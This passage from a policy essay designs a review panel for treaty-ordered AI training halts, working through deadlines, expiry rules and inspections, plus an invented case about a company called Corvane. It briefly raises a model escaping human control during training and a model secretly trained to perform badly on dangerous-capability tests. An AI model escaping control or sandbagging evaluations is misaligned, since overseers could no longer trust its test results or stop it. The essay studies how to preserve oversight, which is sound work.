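The developer would need a dialogue stage to answer the case against it, and the panel would need one to obtain the developer's records. The developer should have to preserve those records as soon as the halt begins and produce them by a fixed date. For disputes between governments, the draft allows 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for an explanation.

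The panel's questions could reveal a secret. If the panel asked about a meeting that only eight people had attended, the company could start looking for the informant among them. The panel could instead ask for every test result from the past month, but it would then have much more to read. A large company might also send more documents than the panel could read in time. A small developer accused by a foreign intelligence agency would have far fewer resources, so it should have a security-cleared advocate.

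Petitioners now receive a redacted copy of the Ombudsperson's report, but the public does not. A training halt would affect many more people than a sanctions listing, so the panel should publish a redacted version of its report within days of its decision. The company should not control the redactions the way Anthropic did with METR's assessment, and neither should the government that supplied the evidence. The panel could hear their objections and then decide what to redact.

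An AI halt body could also label each redaction as protecting an intelligence source, dangerous technical knowledge or a commercial secret. Commercial redactions could end after a year or two, when the secret methods would probably be out of date. If nearly all the important evidence was too dangerous to publish, the labels would not help much, and the public would have to trust the panel as it has to trust the Ombudsperson.

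### Deadlines

The UN's time limits were meant to stop petitions from dragging on, but a government that wants to keep a listing loses nothing by replying late.

An AI halt body could adopt rules that penalize whichever side causes a delay. If the body was late with its evidence, the halt would lapse. If the developer was late with its records, the halt would last that many days longer. The panel could allow one extension for a delay that was nobody's fault, such as a reliable test that takes three weeks, and publish its reason.

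### Reverse consensus and expiry dates

Reverse consensus stopped a single member from blocking a recommended delisting in the Committee. The same problem could arise if both the United States and China had to agree before a halted developer could resume. Either country could then keep the other's companies idle indefinitely.

But in a council of two, reverse consensus would let either government end a halt once the panel recommended ending it. The United States could free an American company by refusing to continue the halt, even if the panel had made a serious mistake. Unlike a mistaken delisting, the release of a dangerous model might be impossible to reverse.

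Another option is a halt that ends on a fixed date unless someone renews it. According to the Charity & Security Network, the like-minded States proposed in 2012 that some UN listings expire after 36 months unless renewed, but names on the 1267 list still have no expiry date. The AI draft already applies the idea to urgent changes in its general limits. The head of the technical body could make such a change immediately, but it would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. A pause order against one developer would have no such time limit.

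Long halts could expire every 90 days unless the panel renewed them. If renewal instead required the two governments to agree, the developer's own government could again end a halt by refusing.

Finke points out two weaknesses of a fixed end date for a whole agreement. Companies that expected the limits to end could prepare to expand immediately afterward, and everyone with an interest would lobby around that date. Both weaknesses would also apply to individual halts. With a 90-day halt, the lobbying would start again every three months.

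Expiry could also let a developer release a dangerous model just because nobody was available to decide. The Ombudsperson's post was empty for almost a year after Marchi-Uhel left, and the same could happen to the panel. To reduce this risk, an expired halt could allow only steps that inspectors could reverse. The developer could resume training under monitoring, since inspectors could stop it again, but would need the panel's approval to release the model or copy it to another site.

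This compromise would not be safe for a model that might escape human control during training. In that case, the halt would have to continue until the panel decided, even if a vacancy made the wait unfair to the developer. Governments would have to define this exception narrowly, or the halt body could claim it applied to every model.

A rule like reverse consensus would be better suited to inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under the AI draft, the United States and China would both have to approve an inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Letting inspections proceed unless both governments objected would be safer, because an unnecessary inspection might delay a company by a few days, but blocking a necessary one could hide a dangerous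 run.

### An invented case

The following invented case assumes a treaty that includes the changes suggested above. The treaty requires a halt if a model can carry out a simulated cyberattack on a power grid without help in at least 25 per cent of attempts. A company called Corvane is training a large model when a foreign government reports that the model succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. The report comes from an informant who saw the figure at a meeting of eight people.

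- **Day 0.** The halt body orders Corvane to stop training for ten days and preserve its records. Inspectors make sure that the company has saved the model and that nobody copies it off the site.
- **Day 1.** Corvane contests the order. A judge and two specialists with no ties to the company form the panel and receive all the evidence.
- **Day 2.** The panel questions the foreign intelligence agency about its informant. The agency will not let the panel mention the meeting, so the panel asks Corvane for all its cyberattack test results from the past month by the end of the next day.
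- **Day 3.** Corvane sends a summary that reports 3 successes in 20 attempts, but one detailed log is missing.
- **Day 5.** The log arrives two days late, which moves the end of the halt from day 10 to day 12. It shows nine successes, but staff had given the model hints in six of them. The informant reported the number accurately without knowing about the hints.
- **Day 6.** The specialists start to repeat the test on a copy of the model with no internet connection. It succeeds in 7 of the first 40 attempts. If its true success rate were 25 per cent, a result this low or lower would still occur about 18 per cent of the time, so they continue.
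- **Day 9.** The model has now succeeded in 27 of 160 attempts, or 17 per cent. With a true rate of 25 per cent, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of so few successes.
- **Day 10.** Corvane and the halt body comment on the panel's draft findings. A security-cleared advocate challenges the intelligence on Corvane's behalf in a closed session.
- **Day 11.** The panel votes two to one to let training resume. One specialist dissents because a more skilled attacker might get better results from the same model.
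- **Day 12.** The halt ends. Inspectors will repeat the test after each further tenth of the training run, and Corvane may not release the model until it passes a final review.

| Who | What they learn on day 0 | What they learn after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Corvane | The run, the threshold and the fact that a government supplied confidential evidence | The panel's reasons and test results, but not the informant's report or which government supplied it |
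| Corvane's own government | The same as Corvane | The same as Corvane |
| Other treaty members | The company's name, the threshold and the latest end date | The vote, the success rate and the conditions for resuming, but not how the test works |
| The public | That the body has stopped a run at Corvane for up to ten days, and the general type of danger | A redacted report with the vote, the success rate, the dissent and the reason for each redaction |

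Corvane might still guess who the informant was, since few people knew the original figure. The panel could also have reached the wrong result if Corvane had secretly trained its model to perform badly on such tests. Repeating the test would not have exposed this unless the specialists had also examined the model's training.

### What to copy, adapt or leave out

| Ombudsperson's feature | Choice for an AI halt body | Reason |
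|---|---|---|
| Review only after the measure takes effect | Leave out where possible | The body can review planned runs in advance and emergency halts within days. Only hidden sites require complete surprise. |
| Independent reviewer with access to secrets | Adapt | Someone independent must see the evidence, but a judge needs specialists who can repeat the tests. |
| Access arrangements signed in advance | Copy | A ten-day review leaves no time to negotiate. Developers should sign them as well as governments. |
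| Published standard of proof | Adapt | The body should test the facts separately from the risk, so that a frightening rumour cannot justify a long halt. |
| Dialogue with the affected party | Adapt | The developer often holds the best evidence, so it must produce records as well as answer questions. |
| Reasoned report with redactions | Adapt | The public needs a version too, and the panel should control the redactions and explain them. |
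| Fixed time limits | Adapt | The limits should be days rather than months, and whoever causes a delay should bear its cost. |
| Reverse consensus | Leave out for ending halts | Either leading government could free its own company, and a mistaken release may be irreversible. Halts that expire unless the panel renews them are safer if expiry allows only reversible steps. |
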